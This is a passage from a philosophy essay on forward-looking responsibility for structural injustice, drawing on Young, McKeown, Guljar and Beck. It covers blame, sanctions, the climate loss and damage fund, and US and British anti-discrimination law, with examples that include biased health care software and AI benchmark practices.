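Marin prefers to start from people's positions in a structure, not their roles. Her example is the "wages for housework" campaign, which urged women to demand pay for work they did at home. This demand can disrupt the arrangement from inside because other people depend on the work, but it is not a way of being a better housewife. The two accounts seem compatible in practice, since a person might improve a role at work and refuse one at home.

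People with little time for either could still take on the scaffolding responsibilities that Hobbs proposes, which are to support other people's activism. According to the University of Leeds, he argues that political movements have relied on such support since the civil rights movement. A resident of Sandy's city might look after a tenant organiser's children during meetings, lend a room or give money for leaflets.

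Scaffolding makes responsibility easier to bear, but not everyone can choose it. If all the residents offer to look after children and nobody organises the tenants, there is no activism to support. Hobbs's point that society needs a division of labour explains why some people may do less, but it doesn't settle who must do more. Young's parameters help with that question, since someone with a flexible job, a large network and a secure home has less reason to do no more than lend a room.

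### Whether this burdens the victims

Counting interest as a reason for responsibility seems to further burden the people who suffer the injustice. Garment workers already work long hours for little pay, and this can sound as if they must also organise the campaign.

Young replies that responsibility, as she defines it, does not imply blame. Under the liability model, people who blame victims usually do so to excuse everyone else, but a shared responsibility excuses nobody. She adds that the workers know the conditions best and have relationships with one another that make organising easier. Reforms that leave them out tend towards paternalism even when they do no harm.

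Other philosophers reach similar conclusions in different ways. Ann Cudd argues that the oppressed have a duty to resist because they contribute to the harm of oppression. Nuti argues that the disadvantaged owe solidarity to others in the same situation. Schwenkenbecher (2020) takes no side. She counts every capable moral agent as an ordinary citizen, but adds that their obligations need not be equally distributed.

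Young's reply gives a stronger reason for reformers to listen to victims than for victims to have a duty to act. If a seamstress knows which fire exits the managers lock, the campaign needs her information, and she should have a say in what it demands. But her interest and knowledge support a right to take part better than a duty to do so. Gunnemyr argues that a duty also requires a reasonable opportunity to act. The people who can act safely then have a duty to make it safer for her to speak.

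### Correcting the health care software

The software that predicted spending instead of illness underestimated Black patients' needs. Suppose six organisations want to correct it: the vendor, a hospital, an insurer, a state regulator, a coalition of patient groups and a standards body. The standards body did not contribute to the harm, which began long before it opened last year.

The practical work is fairly easy to divide, because effectiveness, ability and power all lead to the same division. Only the vendor can change what its software predicts. The hospital can compare the scores with its own records of how ill patients are. The insurer can refuse to pay for software that nobody has tested in this way. The regulator can require the same test of every vendor, so that a careful company does not lose business to a careless one. The patient groups can explain what spending records miss,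 for example when people skip appointments because they cannot leave work. The standards body can write the test, since it has no software to sell.

Before the correction, each organisation could have been doing its ordinary job well. The vendor predicted spending accurately and the hospital followed the scores, but nobody was responsible for asking whether spending was the right thing to predict. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. When no one has such a task, someone has to create a role for it, and an organisation that played no part in the original harm may be well suited to fill that role.

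Deciding who pays for the work is harder. Suppose, with invented numbers, that testing and correcting the software costs $600,000 a year. The table shows what each organisation would pay if the cost were split equally, in proportion to the money each can spare (ability), or in proportion to what each gains from the software (benefit).

| Organisation | Money to spare | Yearly gain from the software | Equal shares | By ability | By benefit |
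|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer | $50,000,000 | $3,000,000 | $100,000 | $300,000 | $180,000 |
| Vendor | $40,000,000 | $6,000,000 | $100,000 | $240,000 | $360,000 |
| Hospital | $8,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $100,000 | $48,000 | $60,000 |
| Regulator | $1,500,000 | $0 | $100,000 | $9,000 | $0 |
| Standards body | $450,000 | $0 | $100,000 | $2,700 | $0 |
| Patient groups | $50,000 | $0 | $100,000 | $300 | $0 |

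Equal shares are impossible, because the patient groups would owe twice the money they have. Whether the cost is divided by ability or by benefit, the vendor and the insurer together pay 90 per cent of it, and the only real dispute is which of them pays more. Dividing it by desert, meaning who created the risk, would favour charging the vendor more, since it chose what the software predicts. The standards body pays almost nothing but has one of the most important tasks, writing the test, so the cost of that work should come out of the shared $600,000.

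The principles conflict most over control. If votes were proportional to payments based on ability to pay, the patient groups would have 0.05 per cent of the votes, although their members have the most at stake. Need supports giving them a much larger say, while effectiveness supports leaving technical choices to the vendor. As a reasonable compromise, the vendor could show whom the software would select under each possible target, and the patient groups and the hospital could choose the target. The shared budget could pay the patient groups' members for their time.

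The organisations also need to agree on what happens if one of them does not do its part. If the vendor refuses to change the target, the regulator is probably best placed to act next, and the hospital could stop using the scores in the meantime. Valentini's point about contracts and roles is a reason to settle this in advance, since a written agreement to step in would let patients demand what might otherwise be a favour.

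## What becomes of blame

Young left blame out of her model partly for a practical reason. She thought that people blamed for a structural injustice become defensive and look for somebody else to blame, which she called "blame-switching". A landlord in Sandy's city who hears that landlords cause homelessness can point to the council's zoning rules, and the council can point back at the landlords. Both would be naming a real cause, so they could argue for years while families lost their apartments.

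Young thought blame could be appropriate when an official makes a disastrous decision without proper information, as Guljar (2026) points out in *Reimagining Justice Beyond Blame*. But she objected to blame for harms that ordinary social processes repeatedly produce. Borrowing from Nietzsche, she feared that people who want a culprit for such harms will dwell on the past instead of changing what happens next.

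### Does blame make people defensive?

Young's claim is a prediction about how people react. Beck (2020), in *Two forms of responsibility*, calls it an empirical matter and doubts that it holds in general. It may be true of people who have only just learned of their connection to an injustice and need time to adjust. But Beck thinks most people can now easily find out about sweatshops and climate change, and that indifference is the more common problem. Blame might disturb indifferent people more than gentle language would. Beck offers no measurements of public attitudes to support this judgement.

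Guljar sides with Young and cites *Shame and Guilt* (2002), a book by the psychologists June Tangney and Ronda Dearing, as evidence that both emotions often lead people to deny, avoid and shift blame. However, the book is best known for distinguishing the two. Shame is a painful judgement of oneself as a whole and tends to go with withdrawal and anger, while guilt concerns a particular act and tends to go with a wish to apologise or repair the damage. This research therefore supports Young's claim much better for shame than for guilt. For example, councillors would probably become defensive if told that they are heartless, but might not if told that they voted against 400 apartments last year.

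An older experiment comes closer to Young's cases, because the people in it had done nothing wrong themselves. For *Guilty by Association* (1998), Bertjan Doosje, Nyla Branscombe and colleagues had Dutch students read a favourable, unfavourable or mixed account of their country's colonial rule in Indonesia. After the mixed account, students who identified weakly with the Netherlands felt more guilt than those who identified strongly with it. After the other two accounts, the strength of their identification made little difference.

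Accounts of structural injustice are nearly always mixed, since most of the people involved have acted lawfully and often for good reasons. The result therefore suggests that Young was partly right. Members of a landlords' association may well reject an accusation that a landlord with no loyalty to the group would accept. But the experiment measured feelings about a distant past and did not compare blame with a forward-looking appeal. A direct test of Young's claim would make each kind of appeal to similar groups of people, about the same injustice, and record months later who had joined a campaign or changed a policy.

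Leaving out blame might also achieve less than Young hoped. In her posthumous book *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), she describes four excuses people use to avoid responsibility. They treat social processes as forces beyond anyone's control, deny that they are connected to the harm, attend only to the people immediately around them, or say that the problem is not their job. People can make these excuses even when no one blames them. For example, a homeowner can use all four when a campaigner politely asks her to support new apartments.

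The homeowner also probably wouldn't notice the difference between blame and the criticism that Young allows. If criticism makes her just as defensive, Young's practical argument against blame would also apply to criticism, which Young wanted to keep.

### Blame for neglecting a task

Martha Nussbaum, who wrote the foreword to *Responsibility for Justice*, raises a more basic difficulty. She argues that if people ought to take up a responsibility and let the time for it pass, they are guilty of not having taken it up, even though the duty was about the future when they acquired it.

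Suppose voters in Sandy's city elect a new council, which learns in its first month that high deposits are making families homeless. It could limit deposits at little cost. Four years later it has done nothing. Nobody could have blamed the councillors for the state of the housing market when they took office, but by the end of their term they can be judged on their own failure to act.

Young could reply that the responsibility always concerns the present. The council ought to limit deposits today, as it ought to have yesterday, and there is no point in judging its past conduct. This reply is consistent, but it implies that a council that has failed to limit deposits for four years is in the same position as one that took office this morning. A family that lost its apartment in the third year has a complaint against only the first council.

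Beck avoids the problem by separating blame for merely being connected to an injustice from blame for doing nothing about it. Nobody deserves the first, since it is almost impossible to live without such connections, but people can deserve the second if they had a responsibility to act. The council is to blame for neglecting its task, not for causing the shortage. This seems right, and it works equally well for non-contributors. The charity that opened last month cannot be at fault for the city's high rents, but it could be at fault if it raised money for deposit guarantees and left it in the bank.

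The reply also limits how much blame is appropriate. In the earlier invented example, there would be 1,000 family-months of homelessness in a year without reform, and a limit on deposits would reduce this to 500. Over four years without reform, the city would have 4,000 family-months, of which the council could have prevented 2,000. The council should be blamed for those 2,000 at most, and for less if it had good reason to doubt that a limit would work or spent the time on something more urgent.

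Blame can be more specific when there are fewer ways to do one's part. Beck thinks it is normally unreasonable to blame an individual for not taking a particular action, because people can contribute to structural change in many ways. A resident who never went to a tenants' meeting may have written to the newspaper or given money. It is reasonable to blame people for doing nothing or too little, or for making an injustice worse, as a rich person does by paying lobbyists to promote policies that harm the poor. The council has less choice than the resident because only it can change the rule on deposits, so its critics can point to exactly what it failed to do.

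Beck concludes that Young's two models are not really distinct, since people can look back and forward under both. Beck would instead distinguish responsibilities by what they require people to act on. Interactional responsibility concerns how people treat one another directly, and structural responsibility concerns changing the rules and conditions under which they do so. For example, a landlord meets an interactional responsibility by returning a deposit promptly and a structural one by campaigning for lower deposits. Beck allows that structural responsibility can rest on humanitarian grounds alone, even for people with no connection to the injustice, though having contributed to it is a weighty further reason.

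Nussbaum also worries about motivation, because people who can never be guilty of neglect seem to get a free pass. Guljar answers that public pressure can hold them to account without guilt. The campaign against sweatshops succeeded by putting organised pressure on powerful companies rather than by making every shopper feel guilty. Guljar adds that Nussbaum herself has argued that compassion motivates people better than guilt or shame.

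These answers explain why private guilt may be unnecessary, but they do not remove blame. When students tell the press that a company could improve its factories and refuses to, they are blaming the company. The campaign is better evidence that blame can work when it has a specific target and demand. It may work less well on a large public that does not know what to do.

### Sanctions without a culprit

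Guljar accepts Young's view that blame is a poor fit for structural injustice, but thinks it would be intolerable if nobody faced consequences. Victims often demand accountability because they want others to recognise what happened to them. Guljar draws on Jean Améry, a survivor of torture and Auschwitz, who held that victims who demand punishment want the wrongdoer to acknowledge the wrong more than they want the wrongdoer to suffer. Victims of structural injustice have no torturer or camp guard who could do this. The courts that might provide accountability are also part of the problem, since laws often create the victims' vulnerability.

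Guljar therefore proposes "transformative sanctions", which are punitive or partly punitive measures that aim mainly to disrupt an unjust structure. They are imposed for their expected effect, not because anyone deserves them. In 2013, for example, a federal court found that the New York Police Department's practice of stopping and searching people violated the Constitution. The court ordered the department to change its training, supervision and monitoring, but did not punish individual officers.

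Guljar identifies five existing measures that can work in this way:

- Courts can order an institution to reform, as they did when they told American school boards to end segregation.
- Regulators can bar executives from running companies or remove a police force's certification.
- Those who gained from an unjust structure can pay for reform. After the 2008 financial crisis, Washington State received $1.8 million for foreclosure prevention from a settlement with Bank of America.
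- Public inquiries can record what happened, as South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission did.
- Governments can impose fines or monitored agreements on whole organisations.

Young's four parameters then become a test for sanctions, which are justified only if the agent has the power to change the structure, impunity would protect an unearned advantage, the affected communities want the measure, and it would help people to organise. Suppose that the vendor of the health care software refuses to make it predict illness instead of cost, and patient groups ask the regulator to act. The regulator could order a new prediction target and publish the test results. This sanction would meet all four conditions, because the vendor can change the software and earns money from it, the patient groups want action, and patients elsewhere could use the results to question their own hospitals.

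The standards body in the same example would not face sanctions, even if it agreed to write the test for biased software and never did. That would be a bad failure, but the body gained nothing from the bias and so had no unearned advantage to protect. Guljar's sanctions therefore cover powerful agents who benefit, and leave out many non-contributors who neglect a task. This may be fair, since losing the task and its funding would often be consequence enough, but it means the proposal only partly answers Nussbaum.

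The examples also give weaker support than they seem to, because each measure followed a violation of the law or an accusation of one. The New York court had found that the police violated people's rights. Segregated schools were unconstitutional, and Bank of America was settling claims of unfair lending. Guljar's own illustration, a company that pollutes a neighbourhood, also includes a test of fault, since it disqualifies executives who "knowingly" maintained harmful practices.

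An old objection to punishing people for the sake of the effects is that the most effective target may be innocent. Closing down one small landlord's well-run business might frighten every other landlord in Sandy's city into lowering deposits. Guljar would require a public justification, the consent of the affected communities, a right of appeal, regular reviews and published records. The landlord could appeal by arguing that the sanction was disproportionate or that he bore no responsibility. These safeguards would probably protect him, but only because the appeal body would ask what he had done or failed to do.

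It seems better to choose measures by their expected effects, but to impose punitive ones only on agents who neglected a responsibility they could have met. An order to publish test results is hardly a punishment, so it needs much less justification than barring somebody from a profession. Guljar does not claim to have settled these matters and leaves open whether the sanctions would need new institutions.

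### Injustices that somebody could end

In her chapter of Browne and McKeown, McKeown divides structural injustice into three kinds according to what powerful agents know and can do. Earlier sections mentioned only the avoidable kind.

| Kind | Are the unjust outcomes foreseeable or intended? | Could powerful agents remedy them? | McKeown's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | Neither | No, only wholesale social change would help | Possibly climate change |
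| Avoidable | Foreseeable | Yes, but they fail to | Housing deprivation |
| Deliberate | Intended, because powerful agents benefit | Yes, but they keep the injustice going | Sweatshop labour |

The distinction depends on how much room people have to act. McKeown argues that structures give people incentives but do not force them to behave in a particular way. A landlord who lowers his rents loses some income. A tenant who campaigns for lower rents may get a bad reference and find it hard to rent another home. Both act within the same structure, but the landlord can act against his interests much more easily than the tenant can.

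Landlords also depend on other people for their power. Courts enforce evictions, the police carry them out, and the state protects property rights. McKeown borrows the philosopher Thomas Wartenberg's idea that such people and institutions form an "alignment" behind the powerful. If some of them withdraw their support, the powerful lose some of their power. Tenants can also form their own alignment, such as a union, or the state can provide public housing as an alternative. Reformers therefore have several places to start, and more people might be to blame for leaving things as they are.

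McKeown holds agents morally responsible both for perpetuating deliberate injustices and for leaving avoidable ones in place. She argues that multinational clothing companies keep labour costs low by lobbying governments, setting their own industry's standards and manipulating consumers. Their plans may not work as intended because many other people act too, but trying to perpetuate an injustice can deserve blame even when the attempt fails. Agents in a purely structural injustice have only the responsibility without blame that Young describes.

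McKeown doubts there are any pure cases. Even climate change is an uncertain one, because states and companies could do far more than they do, and some have promoted fossil fuels for their own gain. She counts it as a possible case because she thinks ending it may require a different economic system. The category is rather unstable, since a problem that only everyone together can solve may still involve many smaller failures by particular agents.

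An injustice can count as avoidable even if the powerful agents who could end it did not help to produce it. A rich foundation that could end a city's evictions but ignored them would be such an agent, just as a landlord would. But like the government that fails to reform the housing market, the foundation is to blame only if it already had a responsibility to act. McKeown's typology can therefore help to identify neglect, but only after a separate argument has shown that the agent had a duty.

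An injustice can also move from one kind to another. When hospitals first bought software that predicted spending, most had probably not considered that it would understate Black patients' needs. After Obermeyer and colleagues published their findings in 2019, any vendor could have checked its own product, and a vendor that did not was leaving an avoidable injustice in place. A vendor that found the bias and kept it because hospitals wanted to save money would be maintaining it deliberately. The software would be the same, but people would know more about it and so have fewer excuses. Browne, who emphasises that the causes of structural injustice are hard to trace, also describes transitions between structural injustices and those for which somebody is at fault.

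*The Benchmark Trap* applies McKeown's second category to benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare AI systems. It finds four forms of oppression that Young described: exploitation, marginalisation, powerlessness and cultural imperialism. For example, the most popular tests of language models measure performance in English, so researchers who work on less widely used languages receive little recognition. Users and regulators also have to rely on scores they cannot check. The paper cites a review of 445 benchmarks, which found that more than half used a contested definition of what they measured or no definition.

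The paper does not consider every researcher who uses these tests blameworthy, because the standards grew out of many small and often well-intentioned decisions. It distinguishes these researchers from well-funded companies, which did not impose the system on everybody but use it and shape it. These companies can do more to improve matters and so bear a greater share of the responsibility.

Some of the paper's examples can be assessed without a theory of structural injustice. OpenAI paid Epoch AI to create a mathematics test called FrontierMath, and Epoch AI agreed to keep the partnership secret until OpenAI had announced results for its o3 model. Meta's former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, said that the company's staff had used different versions of its Llama 4 model for different tests to get better results. These were decisions by particular organisations, and anyone who thinks them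 wrong can blame those organisations in the usual way.

The structural part is harder to classify. A company that stopped advertising its test scores would lose publicity while its competitors carried on, so it could not end the practice alone. The paper also acknowledges that there is no better alternative to benchmarks yet, so it is less clear whether anyone could remedy all the harms. But companies can already disclose who paid for a test, define what it measures and fund tests in more languages. The injustice seems avoidable to that extent, and a company that refused even these steps would be more blameworthy than a researcher who reported a score because reviewers expected one.

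### Those who profited

A reform that ignores blame may also spare people who profited from the injustice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Sandy's city has 15,000 households and pays for the $600,000 deposit scheme with a $40 tax on each. One landlord has earned an extra $2 million because the shortage raised his rents. He and Sandy each pay $40. He keeps the rest of the $2 million, and the scheme may even help him fill his apartments.

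Sandy may receive nothing, because the guarantees help families who will look for an apartment next year and she lost her savings and her home last year. A comparison between a future with the reform and a future without it leaves out her loss. People who demand reparations can reasonably say that such a reform treats a past injustice as useful information about the future and gives nothing back to those who suffered it.

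The case is strongest where the injustice was deliberate. If the landlord had paid lobbyists to block new apartments so that rents would stay high, he would have made his money partly by keeping other people in need. It would then be odd to ask him for $40 and thank him for contributing. Guljar thinks that people with unearned advantages have a special responsibility to fund reform even where nobody acted wrongly. This is the principle that beneficiaries should pay.

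A defender of the forward-looking argument can accept much of this. If privilege determines who pays, as suggested in the previous section, the city could charge landlords more than tenants without accusing anyone. There is also a forward-looking reason to recover profits from deliberate injustice. If people who block new housing always keep what they earn from it, others have an incentive to do the same elsewhere. Any estimate of a reform's effects should include this incentive.

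Neither measure gives Sandy her savings back. To recover them, she needs a separate claim based on what happened to her and who should compensate her. The forward-looking argument does not rule out such a claim, just as a charity that guarantees deposits does not prevent a tenant from suing a landlord who cheated her. The danger is that a council will treat the new scheme as settling all past wrongs. It could avoid this by stating that the scheme is not compensation, and by setting up an inquiry or a claims process for families who have already lost their homes.

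Reparations take time, because someone has to establish who profited and by how much, and Sandy's landlord would have every reason to dispute the figures. If the council waited for the result before guaranteeing any deposits, more families would become homeless. It makes sense to start the reform with whatever money is available and recover part of it later from those who turn out to owe it.

### A climate fund without liability

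Governments have tried something similar with climate change. In climate negotiations, "loss and damage" means the harm that countries suffer from a changing climate, such as floods, failed harvests and rising seas. Many of the worst-affected countries have emitted very little. Governments included an article on loss and damage in the 2015 Paris Agreement, but recorded in the accompanying decision that it provides no basis for liability or compensation. Rich countries had long resisted creating such a basis, and the article might have been dropped without this exclusion.

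Governments later agreed to create a fund to help developing countries respond to loss and damage, without making anyone pay as a wrongdoer. At the 2023 climate conference in Dubai, they made initial pledges of about $661 million, according to Climate Funds Update (2026), which tracks climate finance. They left all contributions voluntary and did not agree there on how to secure lasting finance. The first set of projects has a budget of $250 million for 2025 and 2026, according to a report by the fund's board, published by the United Nations climate body (UNFCCC, 2025).

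Countries requested a total of $2.8 billion in the first round, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' digest of a news report, *Climate Loss And Damage Fund Exists, But The Money Doesn't* (2026). The start-up budget would cover about 9 per cent of that, and the whole $661 million less than a quarter. A story in the Danish newspaper B.T., *Historisk fond til klimaerstatninger kan blive tømt næste år* (2026), reports that the fund may run out of money in its first year. Its headline refers to the money as climate compensation, which the 2015 decision was meant to exclude.

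The loss and damage fund has been slow to pay. *Loss and damage negotiations expose continuing divide over finance* (Hong, 2026) describes talks at the November 2026 climate conference in Antalya for Third World Network, an organisation that campaigns for developing countries. New Zealand argued there that it was too early to give the fund further guidance because its board had not yet approved any requests. After floods in Nepal and China in August, the board held its first extraordinary meeting and provisionally set aside another $21.6 million to test a way of accepting requests outside the normal period. Eco-Business' *Loss and damage fund faces US$2.8bn gap as first projects move ahead* reports that a board meeting in Manila would consider the first projects, in Caribbean and African countries.

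The Antalya negotiations suggest that the money is missing because developed countries resisted being given the task of providing it, and not simply because nobody has to accept blame. The poorest countries wanted a text that called on developed countries to provide substantial and predictable grants, which would have given developed countries a task without accusing them of anything. Switzerland preferred wording about resources from all sources, and the European Union and Canada objected to adding language from an earlier decision that urged developed countries to contribute. Hong reports that the final text did not even mention the importance of adequate and predictable resources.

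Governments therefore removed the duty as well as the blame. This makes the fund a poor test of the forward-looking argument that agents can have a binding responsibility even when they are not at fault. It is better evidence of the political risk that governments, once free of liability, will treat their remaining responsibility as a favour. But it is hard to know what would have happened otherwise. If poor countries had insisted on liability in 2015, they might now have a stronger claim but no fund, and even a small fund helps a family whose house has flooded.

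The question of liability arose again in July 2025, when the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' main court, gave an advisory opinion on states' climate obligations. It held that both general international law and the climate treaties require states to act with due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate. What a state must do depends partly on its capabilities. A state that breaches its obligations may have to stop, promise not to repeat the breach and make full reparation to the states it has injured. The court also found that the treaties do not replace the ordinary rules on when states are responsible for wrongful acts. The 2015 exclusion therefore gives no general immunity. The opinion is not binding, but courts and negotiators can rely on it.

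The court's reasoning has the same structure as Nussbaum's objection. States have a duty to prevent future harm, and a state that neglects this duty has a past breach to answer for. To receive compensation, an injured state must also show a sufficiently direct and certain causal link between the breach and its losses. A large emitter that ignored its duty might have to pay if an injured state could prove that link. A country with almost no emissions could also be in breach if it refused to cooperate, but a flooded village could not easily trace its losses to that refusal. Other states could justifiably blame the country for neglecting its part, though it would probably owe the village no compensation.

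## What discrimination and AI laws require without proof of fault

The climate opinion concerned what states owe one another. Courts and legislatures have also had to decide whether a school board, a city or a company may, or must, act on a disadvantage it did not cause. The US Supreme Court has rejected such action most firmly, in cases about measures that favour people of particular races.

### "Societal discrimination" in the Supreme Court

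In *Wygant v. Jackson Board of Education* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed a layoff agreement between the school board in Jackson, Michigan, and its teachers' union. Under the agreement, minority teachers could not make up a larger share of those laid off than of the whole staff, so the board laid off some non-minority teachers while keeping minority teachers with less seniority. The lower federal courts upheld the agreement without finding that the board had discriminated in hiring. They relied instead on discrimination in society and minority pupils' need for role models.

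Justice Lewis Powell rejected this reasoning in an opinion that three other justices joined on this point. He did not doubt that American society had discriminated, but he thought "societal discrimination", not traced to a particular institution, was too "amorphous" to justify a racial remedy that works against innocent people. He added that a school district with few Black pupils could use the role-model argument to excuse hiring few Black teachers.

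The same reasoning prevailed in the U.S. Supreme Court's *City of Richmond v. J. A. Croson Co* (1989). In 1983 the city council of Richmond, Virginia, required the main contractors on city building projects to subcontract at least 30 per cent of each contract's value to minority-owned and minority-controlled businesses. About half of Richmond's residents were Black, but minority businesses had received 0.67 per cent of the city's main construction contracts in the previous five years. The council had no direct evidence that the city or its contractors had discriminated.

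J. A. Croson Company, a plumbing and heating firm, submitted the only bid, $126,530, for a contract to fit toilets and urinals in the city jail. After the bidding had closed, the only minority-owned supplier to show interest quoted $6,183 more than Croson had allowed for the fixtures. The city refused to waive the 30 per cent rule or raise the price and decided to invite new bids, and Croson sued.

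Justice Sandra Day O'Connor's opinion applied "strict scrutiny", which allows a government to classify people by race only for a compelling purpose and by means that closely fit it. Richmond failed both parts of the test. The contrast between 0.67 per cent and 50 per cent proved little, because most residents are not qualified to run a building firm. The council should have compared minority firms' share of the qualified subcontractors with their share of the subcontracting money, but it knew neither figure. The 30 per cent quota was not based on any measured injury. It also covered Aleut and Eskimo owners from anywhere in the country, although nobody had shown that Richmond's building trade had discriminated against them.

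Three justices explained that a city could act even if it had not discriminated itself, as long as it had become a "passive participant" in exclusion by local contractors, since public money should not finance private prejudice. But an American city must have solid evidence that someone discriminated, so its power to use a race-based remedy still depends on past fault.

Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting, thought that Richmond, the former capital of the Confederacy, knew what racial discrimination was. He relied partly on national evidence, including a 1975 congressional report that found minorities made up about 16 per cent of the population but owned 3 per cent of businesses and took in 0.65 per cent of business receipts. O'Connor replied that such evidence did little to define the injury in Richmond and could justify a preference of any size or duration.

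### The lack of a stopping point

In her reply, O'Connor restates an objection from the Jackson case, where Powell wrote that the role-model theory had "no logical stopping point". The school board could have kept adjusting its staff every year to match its pupils, long after any effect of discrimination had disappeared. In Richmond, the preference could have lasted until minority firms' share of contracts matched minorities' share of the population. O'Connor also feared that every disadvantaged group would bring its own claim, and that nobody would be able to measure these claims.

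In *Students for Fair Admissions, Inc. v. President and Fellows of Harvard College* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court applied a similar objection to goals for the future and held the admissions systems of Harvard and the University of North Carolina unconstitutional. In 2003 the Court had allowed universities to consider race to obtain the educational benefits of a diverse student body, and had expected that they would no longer need to after 25 years. Neither university could name an end date for considering race. Harvard's aims included training future leaders and producing new knowledge from diverse outlooks. The Court called such goals "commendable" but saw no way for judges to measure them or know when a university had reached them. It also found the universities' racial categories crude, since they put all Asian students into one group.

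Outside university admissions, the Court said its earlier cases had accepted only two purposes for race-based government action: remedying specific, identified violations of the law, and avoiding imminent and serious danger in prisons, such as a race riot. A prison governor who separates prisoners for a few days to prevent a riot does not have to show that anyone has done wrong. The Court therefore accepts some reasons that look only to the future, but it requires an effect that judges can assess and that makes clear when the institution should stop.

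A reform justified by its expected effect can meet this requirement because, as with the deposit guarantees, its justification ends when the disadvantage does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that minority firms in Richmond made up 12 per cent of qualified subcontractors and received 4 per cent of the subcontracting money. The city could have set a similar limit by promising to end its programme once the two shares had matched for three years.

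That limit leaves out people who never started a firm because unions and training schemes had excluded them. O'Connor called it "sheer speculation" how many minority firms Richmond would have had without past discrimination. She seems right, but a forward-looking reformer does not need to know that number, only to estimate how many firms there will be in ten years with and without a training scheme. That estimate is also uncertain, but the city can compare it with what happens and change the scheme.

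An expiry date alone is a weaker answer, because it sets when a programme ends unless someone renews it but gives no reason to think the programme will have achieved its aim by then. The US Supreme Court struck down Richmond's plan even though it ran for only about five years.

Even a well-designed stopping point does not answer the Court's other objection, which concerns the individuals whom a racial preference disadvantages. O'Connor treated equal protection as a personal right, so a contractor who loses work because of the owner's race has a complaint however long the rule lasts. Justice Antonin Scalia went further, arguing that racial preferences reinforce the habit of thinking by race that produced the injustice.

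Justice John Paul Stevens came closest to the forward-looking view. He thought courts should judge policies like Richmond's mainly by "their probable impact on the future", but that test can be demanding too, and he agreed that the plan was unconstitutional. He had dissented in the Jackson case because he believed an integrated staff could teach all pupils something that an all-white staff could not. Richmond, by contrast, did not claim that its plan would produce better buildings. Stevens also pointed out that the plan would mostly help minority firms that had survived discrimination, not those that had failed because of it.

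### Anderson's case for integration

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, in *The Imperative of Integration* (2010), gives the kind of reason that Richmond did not. She argues that racial segregation continues to produce disadvantage regardless of who started it. People find jobs, loans and business partners through people they know, so a group that lives and works apart from those who control these things gets fewer of them. Segregation also encourages stigma, because outsiders attribute the group's poverty to its supposed character, and makes it easier for officials to neglect the group's interests. Even an institution that has never discriminated therefore has a reason to help integrate society.

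On this view, someone who gains a job or a college place through affirmative action is a partner in breaking down segregation, not a recipient of compensation. This partly answers Stevens. If the aim is to have minority contractors working alongside others and recommending one another's staff, it makes sense to choose firms that can do the job well. This aim would also keep a programme from covering groups at random, since Richmond would need evidence that a group was currently segregated there.

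Anderson's goal is easier to measure than Harvard's. Researchers often describe residential segregation with the index of dissimilarity:

S = ½ × Σ |aᵢ/A − bᵢ/B|

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the numbers of people from two groups in neighbourhood i, A and B are the groups' city totals, and Σ means the sum over all neighbourhoods. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white residents live in a city with two neighbourhoods. If 80 of the Black residents and 20 of the white residents live in the first, S is ½ × (0.6 + 0.6), or 0.6, so 60 per cent of one group would have to move to give both neighbourhoods the same mix.

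A city could stop its integration measures once S had fallen far enough that segregation no longer made a measurable difference to people's prospects. American courts would probably still object, because the Supreme Court regards racial balance for its own sake as an illegitimate goal. Anderson can reply that the goal is to end a disadvantage and that the index is only evidence of progress. That seems a good philosophical reply, but it does not help an American public body that wants to select people by race, because the 2023 ruling leaves very little room for any justification for doing so.

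In *Dark Ghettos* (2016), Tommie Shelby accepts the goal of reducing future disadvantage but objects to integration as the means. He argues that Black people may reasonably prefer to live among one another, and that integration often requires disadvantaged people to move and put up with hostile neighbours. He would instead improve housing, schools and work wherever people live. Which approach reduces disadvantage more is partly a factual question, but Shelby's concern about who has to move would remain even if integration worked better.

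### Reforms open to everyone

The American rulings restrict the selection of people by race, but they do not prevent a city from reducing the same disadvantage with measures that anyone can use. O'Connor suggested that Richmond could simplify its bidding procedures, relax its bonding requirements (the financial guarantees builders must provide), and offer training and finance to small firms of all races. She criticised the council for apparently not considering such measures. Scalia accepted a preference for small or new businesses, even if most of its beneficiaries were Black.

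None of this requires proof that anyone discriminated. A city may relax its bonding rules simply because they keep capable builders out. Similarly, any tenant with a steady wage and no savings can apply for the deposit guarantees.

The two approaches can be close, as the health care software shows. If a public hospital made it a policy to swap white patients for sicker Black patients, as Obermeyer and colleagues did in their simulation, it would be selecting patients by race, and the policy would have to pass strict scrutiny. Changing what the software predicts also brings in more Black patients, but it applies the same rule to every patient and does not use their race.

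Some evidence suggests that such reforms can work. In the 1990s the US government's Moving to Opportunity experiment used a lottery to offer some poor families housing vouchers that they could use only in low-poverty neighbourhoods. Raj Chetty, Nathaniel Hendren and Lawrence Katz (2016) found that children who moved with a voucher before the age of 13 earned 31 per cent more in their mid-twenties than similar children whose families had not been offered one. Older children did not gain. Many of the families moved to neighbourhoods where most residents still belonged to minorities, so the result is clearer evidence for reducing concentrated poverty than for racial integration.

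A rule that never mentions race can still face a legal challenge if officials chose it for its racial effects. A selective high school in Fairfax County, Virginia, dropped its admissions test and reserved places for the best students from each middle school. Asian American students' share of offers fell from about 73 to 54 per cent, and a group of parents sued. A federal appeals court upheld the new policy in 2023, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2024. Race-neutral reforms are therefore much safer legally than racial preferences, but the law on them is not completely settled.

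### The British equality duty

In Britain, public bodies must consider disadvantage whether or not they caused it. The public sector equality duty, in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, requires them to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination, advance equality of opportunity and foster good relations between groups. Advancing equality includes reducing disadvantages connected with characteristics such as race, sex and disability. The duty applies whenever a public body carries out its functions, so the body must consider the possible effects of its next decision.

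In 2020, the Court of Appeal applied the duty to AI in a case that civil liberties campaigner Ed Bridges had brought against South Wales Police. The force had tested cameras that compared the faces of passers-by with a list of wanted people. Nobody had proved that the software was less accurate for women or for people from ethnic minorities, but the court found a breach because the force had never taken reasonable steps to check whether it was. The manufacturer had refused to reveal its training data for commercial reasons, and the court held that this did not excuse the police.

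The duty is seriously limited because it governs how a body makes a decision, not what it decides. In 2013 the Court of Appeal overturned the government's decision to close the Independent Living Fund, which helped severely disabled people pay for care at home, because the minister had not properly considered the effect on them. The government reconsidered, reached the same decision and closed the fund in 2015.

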